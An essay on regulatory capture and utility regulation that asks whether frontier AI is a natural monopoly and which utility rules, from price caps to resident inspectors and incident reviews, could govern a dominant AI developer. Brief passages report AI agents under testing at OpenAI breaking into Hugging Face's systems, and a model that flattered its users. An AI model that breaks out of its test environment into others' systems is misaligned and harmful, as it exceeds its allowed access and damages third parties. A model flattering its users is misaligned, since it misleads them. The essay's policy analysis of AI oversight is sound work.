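Most claims of capture rest on weaker evidence than wiretaps and bank records. A critic may point to a rule that suits the industry, or to a commissioner who used to work for it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), complain that scholars often assert capture without showing it. They ask researchers to say what policy would have served the public, in terms that others can dispute. Researchers must then show that actual policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

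Stigler's general claim fares badly on this test. An essay on ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the core weaknesses of his article. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". The high returns that Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found would not pass the test either. Utilities want them, but a commission might also allow them out of caution, or because investors don't trust it to keep its promises.

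Even the Illinois case is hard to judge in full. ComEd's payments are good evidence of corrupt intent. But the main law at issue, passed in 2011, authorized $2.6 billion of ComEd investment outside the normal rate-setting process, with the stated aim of cutting power outages by 20 percent. If utilities had been investing too little, customers may have benefited from the law.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off than with no regulation, from strong capture, where it would be better off with no regulator or an entirely different one. Peltzman's regulator, which sets a price of 6, is weakly captured. Buyers gain 160 at that price, which is less than the 250 they would gain at the average-cost price of 4 but more than the 90 they would gain without regulation.

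### When the regulator breaks its promise

A regulator can also take advantage of the firm. Suppose the regulator promises a price of 4, and investors spend 100 on a network that has no other use. The regulator can then cut the price to 2.50. The firm keeps operating because it still earns 0.50 on each unit above its running costs, but it recovers only about 29 of the 100. Buyers' gain rises from 250 to about 331, so the cut is popular. Economists call this hold-up. Investors who expect it will not build the next network, and buyers will have to go without it.

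American courts limit hold-up by guaranteeing utilities the fair return described in the *Hope* case. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compared telecommunications in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom, and found that private investment depended on some restraint on the regulator.

The restraint took different forms. Chile wrote its pricing method into a law that is difficult to change. In Britain, a new government can change the law easily. But Spiller and Vogelsang (1994) note in *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector* that British courts have a tradition of upholding contracts, which supported the promises made to BT. Jamaica gave its regulator little discretion and continually adjusted prices to provide what many people considered a high return. This made the promise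 to investors credible, but customers paid for it. Spiller and Sampson, in *Regulation, institutions and commitment*, defend this arrangement as a second-best solution for a country with Jamaica's institutions, and report that service had become much better.

In the United States, hold-up may take the milder form of prices too low to pay for enough maintenance and new equipment. Lim and Yurukoglu (2018), in *Dynamic Natural Monopoly Regulation*, looked for this in local electricity distribution, using data from 1990 to 2011. They built a model in which utilities plan ahead and commissions care about low prices but can't commit to future ones. According to their summary in Microeconomic Insights, *Infrastructure investment and regulation*, if commissions could fully commit to the returns they would allow, the value of utilities' capital would rise by about 60 percent and power outages would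 fall by 18 percent. These are simulated effects, and their size depends on how well the model captures how utilities and commissions behave.

Lim and Yurukoglu also used changes in the political makeup of commissions. Commissions with more Republican members allowed higher returns, and the utilities they regulated invested more and had fewer outages. In the simulations, the most conservative regulators achieved about half of the improvement that full commitment would bring. But utilities also lost more electricity in transit under commissions with more Republicans, which Lim and Yurukoglu attribute to laxer monitoring. Total losses average about 7 percent, and customers pay for nearly all of them.

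Lim and Yurukoglu's finding that utilities invest too little is compatible with the evidence that generous returns lead utilities to own more capital than they otherwise would. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found the clearest increase in distribution networks, where Lim and Yurukoglu think utilities build too little, so some of the extra capital may have been worth having. The 2011 Illinois law could then be a real remedy, and investment in the state did rise relative to that of surrounding utilities after it passed. A commission that could make believable promises might get the same investment with a lower return.

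A regulator has power over a utility partly because the utility can't move its equipment, which is also what makes investors nervous. A water company can't move its pipes to another state to avoid rules it dislikes, as a trucking company can with its trucks. It will obey an unwelcome order as long as it earns more by operating than by closing, so the regulator can disallow costs and impose fines without losing the service. This power is strongest over equipment that already exists. A company that needs to raise new money can resist by investing less, and its investors can refuse to provide the money, as Thames Water's did in 2024.

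### Protection that outlasts the monopoly

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to control the railroads, which in many places were the only practical way to move freight. Trucks later gave shippers an alternative. In 1935, Congress put interstate trucking under the ICC as well, rather than relaxing control of the railroads.

Trucking is nothing like a natural monopoly, since a small firm with a few trucks can compete with a large one. Stigler thought there was no respectable case for limiting entry on grounds of scale. Yet the number of licensed carriers in operation fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to fewer than 16,000 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew immensely. By the time he wrote, more than 5,000 applications for new licenses arrived each year. The railroads wanted fewer trucks, and truckers who already had a license wanted fewer rivals. Congress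 did not make entry easy until 1980, and it abolished the ICC at the end of 1995. Trucking comes closer to strong capture than the electricity cases do, because shippers would probably have paid less without any regulation.

Regulators had a better original reason to protect AT&T, because local telephone networks were expensive to duplicate. But the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated AT&T's interstate service, protected the company far beyond those networks. It even upheld AT&T's ban on the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fit over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. A federal appeals court rejected that decision in *Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (1956).

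Long-distance service was harder to open to competition. Microwave radio let rivals such as MCI carry calls between cities without a network of cables, but their entry threatened the revenue that kept local calls cheap. The prices regulators had approved therefore helped preserve the monopoly by giving regulators a reason to resist competition, even if they cared only about households.

A legislature can reduce this risk by letting the regulator's powers expire unless somebody shows that one firm can still supply the market more cheaply than two. That is hard to prove or disprove when rivals have never been allowed to compete, because the incumbent has nearly all the information about costs.

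### Making a regulator independent

Legislatures often give regulators some independence to try to protect them from both companies and politicians. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism* (Gilardi, 2005) reports that Europe had only a few independent regulatory agencies in the early 1980s but many by the end of the century. One reason was that governments that privatized utilities wanted investors to believe their promises.

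Fixed terms let a commissioner refuse a governor who wants a price cut before an election. When the terms expire at different times, a new governor also needs years to remake the commission. After Michigan elected a Democratic governor in 2002, for example, the Republican share of its commission fell over the following years. But a fixed term protects a disloyal commissioner as well as a loyal one, and wouldn't stop a company from paying someone before he takes office, as prosecutors say FirstEnergy did.

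Open records make secret favors riskier. Commissions already restrict private meetings and decide cases on a public record, but neither rule would have revealed the payments in Ohio or Illinois. In Ohio, the evidence included text messages between executives and the future chair. In Illinois, jurors found that ComEd's managers and lobbyists had falsified the company's records. To catch hidden payments like these, auditors need access to what a utility pays its lobbyists and their subcontractors, as well as its operating costs.

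A publicly funded consumer advocate addresses the imbalance Stigler described more directly, because it can hire experts whom no single household would pay for. If the advocate finds evidence that the company's costs are low, the company also gains less from the commission's silence, as Laffont and Tirole's model implies. But the legislature has to protect the advocate's budget, because a company that can influence a commission may also try to get that budget cut.

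Judicial review can protect both investors and the public. Courts can stop a commission from taking investors' property, and they can also stop it from shielding a monopolist without a good reason, as one did in the Hush-A-Phone case. They can do less about hidden information, because a judge reviews the evidence in the record. If the commission has kept proof of a company's low costs out of the record, the judge will not see it.

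In some states voters elect the commissioners, and in others the governor appoints them. The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate argued in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003) that electricity prices are a minor issue in an election for governor, so a governor can appoint commissioners who favor the industry without losing many votes. In a separate election for the commission, prices are the main issue. They found that household electricity prices were lower in states that elect their commissioners. This could mean that elected commissions resist capture better, or that they are quicker to hold down prices at investors' expense, which may later lead to more power cuts for customers.

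Lim and Yurukoglu's results suggest treating the return on capital and the strictness of audits as separate decisions. In their simulations, the public gains when the commission commits to a return on capital and also when it audits waste more strictly. In practice, commissions that allowed higher returns tended to monitor less, but in the model a regulator can commit to a return and still audit strictly.

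## Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend large sums training one, which means using computers to adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Answering a question with the finished model costs very little by comparison. These costs resemble those of the network in the earlier example, which costs 100 to build and then 2 for each unit. Several economists and legal scholars have therefore suggested that AI may be a natural monopoly. Others disagree because they think rivals can catch up with a leading model quickly and cheaply.

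### The case from costs

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that some applications of machine learning may be natural monopolies, particularly where they are expensive to develop and have strong network effects, meaning they become more valuable to each user as other people join. He reasoned that each new query spreads the cost of training more thinly, so the average cost of a query falls. The first application in a market also collects customer data before any rival can, and its developer can use that data to improve the product and attract more customers. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) quotes this reasoning and disputes it.

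Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the most capable foundation models tend toward natural monopoly, while models behind the frontier would face intense competition. Foundation models are large models that others can adapt to many uses. Vipra and Korinek attributed the tendency toward monopoly mainly to the cost of training and considered network effects minor so far. The same model can plan a holiday and find errors in computer code, so a firm that has paid to train it once can enter both businesses. They added that a single producer would be efficient if production cost were the only concern, because developers that train separate models for the same tasks duplicate each other's spending.

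Training costs have also grown quickly. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier models had roughly tripled every year for fifteen years. The computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. At the same growth rate, the computing for a frontier model would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. They think the trend could lead to a trillion-dollar model by the end of the decade, though they note that no sector can grow faster than the economy forever.

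### How cheaply can a rival follow?

Goldstein and Salib accept that training the world's best model is expensive, but argue that a rival can match it six months later for far less. Their main example is GPT-4, which cost OpenAI over $100 million to train and was the best language model of 2023. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. V3 is an open-weight model, meaning DeepSeek published its trained parameters and anyone can run it.

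Critics object that the $5 million figure leaves out the cost of the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out similar costs, and that other companies can now reuse DeepSeek's methods. That makes the comparison fairer, but a new company would still have to find researchers and chips. The delay was also much longer than six months, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, more than a year and a half before V3, although V3 was much more capable than GPT-4.

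Followers save money partly because training methods improve. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. The table combines that rate with the yearly tripling of frontier spending, starting from a leader that spends $1 billion.

| Months later | Cost of matching the original model | Leader's spending on its newest model | Follower's cost as a share of the leader's |
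|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00bn | $1.00bn | 100% |
| 6 | $0.59bn | $1.76bn | 34% |
| 12 | $0.35bn | $3.09bn | 11% |
| 24 | $0.13bn | $9.55bn | 1% |

At these rates, a company needs about 1 percent of the leader's budget to stay two years behind, but a third of it to stay six months behind. Following the leader may also become harder if developers hide their methods. Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023 that OpenAI and Google had stopped publishing the size and design of their best models.

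The gap in quality can be much smaller than the gap in spending, because performance follows a power law. Suppose a model's error rate is proportional to its training computation raised to the power −0.1. Halving the error rate then takes about 1,000 times as much computation, and a rival with a tenth of the leader's computation makes only 26 percent more errors. A shop that wants help answering customers' emails may not notice the difference, but an engineering firm might pay a great deal for the more accurate model if a single mistake can ruin months of work.

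Much of the disagreement is about which models compete with each other. Vipra and Korinek treat the most capable models as a separate market. Goldstein and Salib include all advanced general-purpose models in one market, and argue that a leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can do. If buyers will pay heavily for those tasks, a cheap but less capable model does little to limit what the leader can charge.

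### Wasteful duplication that still pays

Goldstein and Salib also compare training costs with the size of the market. They suppose that a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run for its users, and they put OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 at more than $13 billion. If running costs depend only on the number of queries, one developer can serve these users for $6 billion, while two would spend $7 billion in total because each would train its own model. One developer is cheaper, so on these figures the market is a natural monopoly in the strict sense.

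But the second developer raises the total cost by only a sixth, whereas the second network in the earlier example raised it by half. If the two AI developers shared the $13 billion equally, each would earn $6.5 billion and spend $3.5 billion, so the duplicated training would not keep the second one out of the market. Goldstein and Salib concede that a rival's investment is "in some sense" a loss to society, but they think even modestly better or different service would make up for it. Narechania had made a similar concession about software in general, whose fixed costs are small next to those of a power plant and an electric grid.

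The comparison assumes that prices don't fall when the rival enters. If the two models are interchangeable, each developer will undercut the other until the price barely covers running costs, and neither will recover what it spent on training. Korinek and Vipra reported in 2024 that many observers thought the leading developers were already close to that point. Goldstein and Salib imagine a similar outcome in 2045, with four AI companies that each have $10 trillion in revenue and a 1 percent profit margin. Each would earn about $100 billion a year, too little to pay for a trillion-dollar model. Competition can last longer if customers see differences between models. Goldstein and Salib point out that some users find the personality of Claude, Anthropic's model, less frustrating than ChatGPT's, and suggest that each model may be better at different tasks.

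The $1 billion training cost may also understate fixed costs. A news report that Goldstein and Salib cite warned that OpenAI could spend $7 billion on training and running its models in 2024 and lose $5 billion. Goldstein and Salib attribute such losses mainly to research and growth. But research is a fixed cost too, because a developer pays the same for it whether it has a million users or a billion. Every rival at the frontier also needs its own researchers and experiments. If the fixed cost were $6 billion, the $8 billion left after running costs would cover it for one developer but not two.

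The number of developers the market can support depends on whether revenue keeps up with training costs. With $8 billion left after running costs and $1 billion needed for each developer's training, the market could in principle support eight. If training costs triple each year while revenue and running costs double, it can support five developers after one year, two after three years and only one after four. If revenue and running costs also triple, the number stays at eight. Goldstein and Salib cite a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $25 billion by March 2026, nearly twice the figure they give for 2025. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, a summary of the 2024 paper, quotes a warning that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers, which creates "a growing force towards natural monopoly". The same passage adds that market growth offsets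 this.

### From user data to training environments

Narechania's argument about customer data has weakened since he made it. Developers used to improve their models mainly by training them on more human writing. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Goldstein and Salib argue that progress now depends on building good virtual environments, where a model can practice and a computer can check the results. More user data can also do harm. In 2025, OpenAI had trouble with a model that flattered its users, which Goldstein and Salib take as a sign of too much training on users' preferences. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026) also concludes that regulators' fears of a data-based monopoly are overstated.

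User data could matter again for work that is hard to simulate. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a model learning an electrician's job by watching video and directing a person's hands. Even then, they doubt that the number of customers would matter more than the design of the training.

The change weakens the argument from network effects, but it may strengthen the one from fixed costs. Engineers build a training environment once, however many customers the model serves, and a rival that can't copy the environment must build its own.

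### How long do leads last?

When Vipra and Korinek first circulated their paper in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear technological lead. By November 2024, models from 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, according to Korinek and Vipra. One of those developers, xAI, reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Under the leaderboard's formula, the first-ranked model had about a 55 percent chance of beating the second in a comparison, and a 58 percent chance of beating the fourth.

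These votes may not reveal differences on difficult tasks. By the same formula, the original GPT-4 would still have won about 29 percent of comparisons with OpenAI's newest model, released a year and a half later. Customers also switched more slowly than the technology changed, and OpenAI remained well ahead in users and revenue after rivals had caught up with its models.

The lead has continued to change hands. Goldstein and Salib wrote in 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI could each plausibly claim to have had the best model at some point in the previous two or three years. They add that Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, when its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which were much smaller, then overtook it.

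A frontier model may lose its lead within months, whereas a water main can serve customers for decades. The leading developer has to pay for training again with each generation, so its rivals get regular chances to catch up. In Williamson's account of franchise auctions, the incumbent's advantage came largely from equipment that outlasted the contract. An old model gives an AI developer less protection than such equipment, although the developer keeps its chips, staff and unpublished methods.

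Entry has been open mainly to companies with very rich backers. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Alphabet and Amazon invested in Anthropic. Developers also depend on a few suppliers. In early 2024, Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for the chips used in data centers to train and run AI, by one estimate. Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that parts of the AI supply chain are monopolies or oligopolies. In May 2026, the American think tank CNAS (2026) still found meaningful concentration among both model developers and their suppliers, and considered the future of the model market very uncertain. If a shortage of chips, rather than the cost of training a second model, kept new developers out, a regulator would need to look at the chip market.

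### Could a lead reinforce itself?

A developer's lead could last longer if AI speeds up AI research. Vipra and Korinek noted that even a modest ability of models to improve themselves could change the competition between developers. Their later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence*, describes an "intelligence feedback loop" in which a developer with better internal models makes faster progress on the next models, so its lead keeps growing and may end in a large monopoly.

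For that to happen, the leader has to gain more from AI than its rivals do. If it sells its best model to everyone, rivals can use that model in their own research, so the leader gains more by keeping the model to itself for a time. Rivals can also learn from published work and from employees who change jobs.

Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead of its rivals. Its faster research lengthens the lead by 5 percent a month, while rivals' learning shortens it by 3 percent. At a net 2 percent a month, the lead grows to about 20 months after five years. If the two rates are reversed, it shrinks to less than two months. Small differences in these rates can therefore determine whether the lead grows or shrinks, and outsiders would find the rates hard to measure because much of the work happens inside the companies.

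The record so far fits the second case better, since rivals caught up with GPT-4 and the lead then moved between companies. It is weaker evidence about a future in which AI does most of the research. That research would still need computing power for experiments, and Korinek and Vipra expected computing power to remain scarce. A shortage could slow the feedback, but it could also help a leader that already owned more chips than its rivals.

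### Natural monopoly or temporary dominance?

McNish, in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, argues that a test based only on cost finds natural monopolies almost everywhere. Nearly all software is expensive to write and almost free to copy, yet one video game will never take over the market, because people want variety. He would regulate an asset or service as a natural monopoly only if it met five conditions:

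1. Its economies of scale never run out, because average cost keeps falling or because network effects favor a single supplier.
2. Competing versions differ little.
3. The owner can separate it efficiently from parts of the business that could face competition.
4. It has looked like a natural monopoly for long enough to rule out a passing lead.
5. Regulating it would serve a compelling social purpose.

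McNish mainly has in mind assets such as Google's index of the web. Frontier models probably meet the first condition in part. Developers can spread training costs over any number of users, but network effects are weak. People can also easily use several models at once, which McNish treats as a defense against monopoly.

Given the second condition, the leaderboard evidence can be read in two ways. Developers whose models score similarly compete fiercely today, but similar products also make it harder for several developers to recover their training costs. More developers can survive if their models differ in ways customers care about.

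The third condition concerns the trained model rather than the whole company. Other firms already build products on models they did not train, so some separation between model and products is possible. But a developer may learn from its own products how to improve the model, and separating the two could make that harder.

Frontier models most clearly fail the fourth condition. A regulator that had declared GPT-4 a natural monopoly in September 2023 would have been wrong about its lead within about a year. McNish recommends waiting because it becomes easier over time to tell whether a monopoly comes from scale or from unfair conduct, which antitrust law can address. Narechania, as Goldstein and Salib describe his view, fears that a company will resist regulation more effectively once it has consolidated its position. The risk of waiting is small if leads keep disappearing, but it could be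 very large if the feedback loop takes hold.

The fifth condition depends on what the regulation is for. McNish would almost never regulate just to improve economic efficiency, so making AI slightly cheaper would not be a good enough reason. Korinek and Vipra raise a more serious concern, that whoever controlled AI able to do any cognitive work could gain unprecedented social and political power.

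### What each answer would mean

If duplicating training became so expensive that the market could support only one developer, the history of utilities would apply fairly directly. A government would have the usual reason to let one firm supply the market and to control what that firm does.

If duplication is wasteful but affordable, the reason for protecting one developer from competition is much weaker. A regulator that did so could repeat the mistake the Interstate Commerce Commission made with trucking. It could also slow innovation, since experts disagree about how to improve AI and competing companies can try different approaches. Goldstein and Salib would therefore tolerate some waste and some temporary market power.

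The case for public oversight would remain even if frontier AI were not a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib support regulation of dangers such as AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons, but think rules designed for monopolies are the wrong tools. Vipra and Korinek warn that competition may make some dangers worse by pushing developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety, whereas a single producer might take more account of the harm its systems could do.

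A developer might also dominate because its AI is far more capable than anyone else's, even if a second developer would add little to the total cost. The government could fund a rival, but the rival would not restrain the leader if its model couldn't do the same work. American antitrust law would offer little help if the leader had gained its position through skill.

*Munn v. Illinois* is a closer precedent than natural monopoly theory for regulating an AI developer that people can't avoid, because the decision rested mainly on shippers having no other route. A similar argument could justify public control of such a developer whatever its cost structure, but a regulator would still need another basis for choosing which decisions to control and how to judge them.

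## Which utility rules could govern one dominant AI developer?

A government that regulated a dominant frontier AI developer as a utility could set the developer's prices, make it serve all customers alike, split up its business, approve or reject its investments, limit its profits, inspect its records and review its mistakes. Legislatures gave commissions powers like these mainly to stop monopolists from overcharging customers. Most proposals for overseeing AI aim instead to prevent harm to people who may never have bought anything from the developer. Price control does little for those people and can leave them worse off. Inspection and the power to refuse permission are more useful to them.

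### Price control

A commission could hold a rate case for an AI developer, add up the developer's spending on research, training and computing power, and set a price per query. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman discuss such rate regulation in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, mainly as a support for equal-access rules. Without rate regulation, a developer required to serve everyone could still shut out a rival by charging a prohibitive price.

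Goldstein and Salib think that controlling price and quality would be a disaster for AI. A commission that sets quality standards has to judge in advance which improvements are worth paying for, and they think nobody can do that reliably. They also draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, which implies that firms innovate most when they face enough competition to need new products but not so much that they can't profit from them. On this view, high profits for the leading developers may be useful, because they reward investment in the next model and last only until rivals catch up. Even if AI is a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib might favor doing nothing about it for now. Their argument is weaker for a developer that stays dominant for years, because its high profits would no longer be temporary and it would face little competition.

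A regulator would also struggle to forecast costs. If it expected the cost of answering a query to halve every eight months, a five-year price cap based on that forecast would have to fall by about 65 percent a year, ending at less than 1 percent of its starting level. The final price would be only about 18 percent of the developer's cost if costs actually halved every twelve months, and nearly six times its cost if they halved every six months.

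Even a regulator that forecast costs perfectly might do harm by lowering the price. In the earlier network example, the firm spends a fixed 100 plus 2 for each unit, and it charges 8 per unit if unregulated. Suppose each unit also causes 5 in damage to people who don't buy it.

| Price | Units sold | Buyers' gain plus profit | Harm to outsiders | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (marginal cost) | 60 | 260 | 300 | −40 |
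| 4 (average cost) | 50 | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| 7 (marginal cost plus harm) | 35 | 197.5 | 175 | 22.5 |
| 8 (unregulated) | 30 | 170 | 150 | 20 |

If a utility commission cuts the price from 8 to 4, buyers gain 160 and the firm still breaks even. The commission would normally count that as a success, but society loses 20 because of the harm to outsiders. Raising the price to 7 for everyone would be a crude remedy, because most uses of an AI model do outsiders no damage and a few might do a great deal. An overseer concerned with such harm needs to know what the developer's models can do and how the developer controls them, and a rate case would not reveal either.

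### Equal access and separation

A nondiscrimination rule would require the developer to serve any business that asked, at published prices, and to treat its own products no better than a competitor's. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest such rules for chips, cloud computing, data and foundation models. If the developer sold a coding assistant built on its own model, a rival assistant could use the same model on the same terms.

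The developer could still favor itself in ways that are hard to detect, for example by giving its own assistant faster responses. Rivals that depend on the developer may be afraid to complain. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore consider structural separation, which bars a company from certain lines of business, easier to enforce. A regulator can tell fairly easily whether a company is in a forbidden business. The Hepburn Act of 1906, for example, stopped American railroads from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. Narechania and Sitaraman's leading candidate for separation is cloud computing, where Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have to provide computing power as a utility and could not favor their own AI businesses. A separated company could still turn customers away or overcharge them, so the two rules work best together.

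Goldstein and Salib's objection to price control is weaker against these rules, because they leave other companies more room to experiment. But a duty to serve everyone can conflict with safety. An electricity company has little reason to ask what a customer will do with the power, whereas an AI developer may need to refuse a customer who wants help with a cyberattack. The rule would need an exception for such cases, but the developer could use it to exclude rivals, so someone else would have to decide which refusals were justified.

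Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest a common interface for models, so that a business could change suppliers without rewriting its software. They compare this to the rule that lets telephone customers keep their number when they switch companies. A common interface would do little to restrain a dominant developer unless another model could do the same work.

### Permission before investing or releasing

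American utilities often need a commission's approval before they build a plant. The equivalent for AI would be approval before a developer builds a large data center or trains a model above a certain size. The regulator would have to judge whether the developer could control the result. That is harder than judging whether customers need a plant, as a utility commission does, because nobody knows in advance exactly what a new model will be able to do. If the regulator also judged whether the project was a good investment, Goldstein and Salib's objection to quality standards would apply. The regulator could avoid much of that objection by imposing only safety conditions.

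The leading American proposals would require approval later, before a model's release. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American brokers under government supervision. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in June for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with legal power to block unsafe models.

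Approval at release may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst dangers may arise earlier, while a company is using a model internally. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo, which tests models for dangerous behavior, argues that examining the finished model could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. To prevent such incidents, a regulator would need some authority over training and internal use.

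### OpenAI's limit on its own profits

OpenAI once voluntarily capped its investors' returns. In 2019, it was a nonprofit that needed far more money for computing power than donors were likely to give, so it set up a company, which it controlled, to take outside investment. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors.

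Under these terms, an investor who put in $10 million could take out up to $1 billion. A utility shareholder who earned 10 percent a year and reinvested it would need about 48 years to match that return. The cap would have limited returns only if OpenAI had become extraordinarily profitable, which was the possibility OpenAI had in mind.

In the meantime, the cap constrained very little. OpenAI could charge any price, build any data center and release any model. If investors had reached the limit, the excess would have gone to the nonprofit instead of reducing customers' prices. The limit also rose with the amount invested, much as a utility's allowed profit rises with its rate base. Each dollar from a first-round investor raised it by $100. No commission enforced these terms, and OpenAI could renegotiate them with its investors.

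OpenAI abandoned its cap on investors' returns when it restructured in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose, and investors received ordinary shares. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the company's directors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told employees in May that the cap made sense when it looked as if one developer might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. OpenAI also needed money, and SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had reserved the right to cut its planned investment by billions of dollars if the company did not restructure by the end of the year.

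By Altman's reasoning, a cap on investors' returns is most useful when one developer dominates. But OpenAI removed its cap while it had strong competitors, so that cap will not apply if OpenAI becomes dominant. A legislature could impose a more durable limit, but investors might refuse to fund the developer, as Thames Water's investors refused to fund that company in 2024.

Narechania and Sitaraman have also proposed sharing AI companies' profits with users. Goldstein and Salib reply that the leading developers currently spend all their profits, and a lot of investors' money, on research and development. They strongly favor spreading the gains from AI widely in the long run, but think taxes and ordinary regulation are probably better ways to do it.

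### Standard records and resident inspectors

Commissions prescribe uniform accounts for utilities. An AI regulator might similarly define what counts as an incident, how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and how to record the model's use inside the company. Suppose one developer reports every attempt by a model to access a system without permission, while another reports only successful attempts. The second will look safer even if its models behave worse. Common definitions would fix this, but if one developer dominated, the regulator would have few others to compare it with.

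Records alone don't show whether people follow the rules, so the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. It began doing this in the late 1970s and expanded the program after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Federal rules require a plant's owner to give the inspectors an office and the same immediate access that regular employees have. The inspectors watch operators at work, read records and report to the NRC, which can fine the owner or order it to shut down the reactor. The NRC limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant so that inspectors don't grow too close to the people they oversee.

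Anthropic began a similar arrangement although no law required it. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic hopes the evaluators will come to understand its systems as well as it does. It also wants them to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially.

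Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic may remove details such as customer data and some information about how its models work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified. Other evaluators have less freedom; for example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that does narrow reviews of biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

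Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that big banks get whole teams of examiners who follow a process refined over decades. He doubts that six people can both read all the internal reports and design their own tests.

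OpenAI's evaluators have narrower access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organizations that will examine the company's work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo may interview. OpenAI can also withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce gets access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

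Altman pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of that promise. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that it fell short, but in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) he welcomes the choice of credible partners, since nobody had forced OpenAI to act.

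METR's access at Anthropic looks much like that of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspector, but it depends on Anthropic's continued consent, and the strongest action METR can take is to publish its findings. A federal rule gives the inspector access, and the inspector's agency can shut down the plant.

Legal power does not guarantee good inspection either. In 2002, workers at FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid. The damage had developed over several years with resident inspectors on site, and the NRC had let the company postpone a shutdown that would have revealed it sooner.

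### Reviewing an incident

After an incident, an AI regulator could hold its own version of a prudence review. It would examine whether the developer knew that its agents might leave the test environment, whether anybody had warned the developer, and what a better safeguard would have cost.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how a voluntary review can fall short. Mother Jones reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days on site at OpenAI and ended up with six. They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong or missing key details. A commission holding a prudence review could hire more staff, demand records and question witnesses under oath for months.

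The penalty would also have to be different, because disallowing a cost works only where the regulator sets the price. An unregulated developer already bears the cost of its own failed projects, but it may not bear the cost of harm to a company such as Hugging Face. The regulator would therefore need the power to order compensation or impose fines. As with sewage spills, the fine should be larger than the harm if the regulator detects only some incidents.

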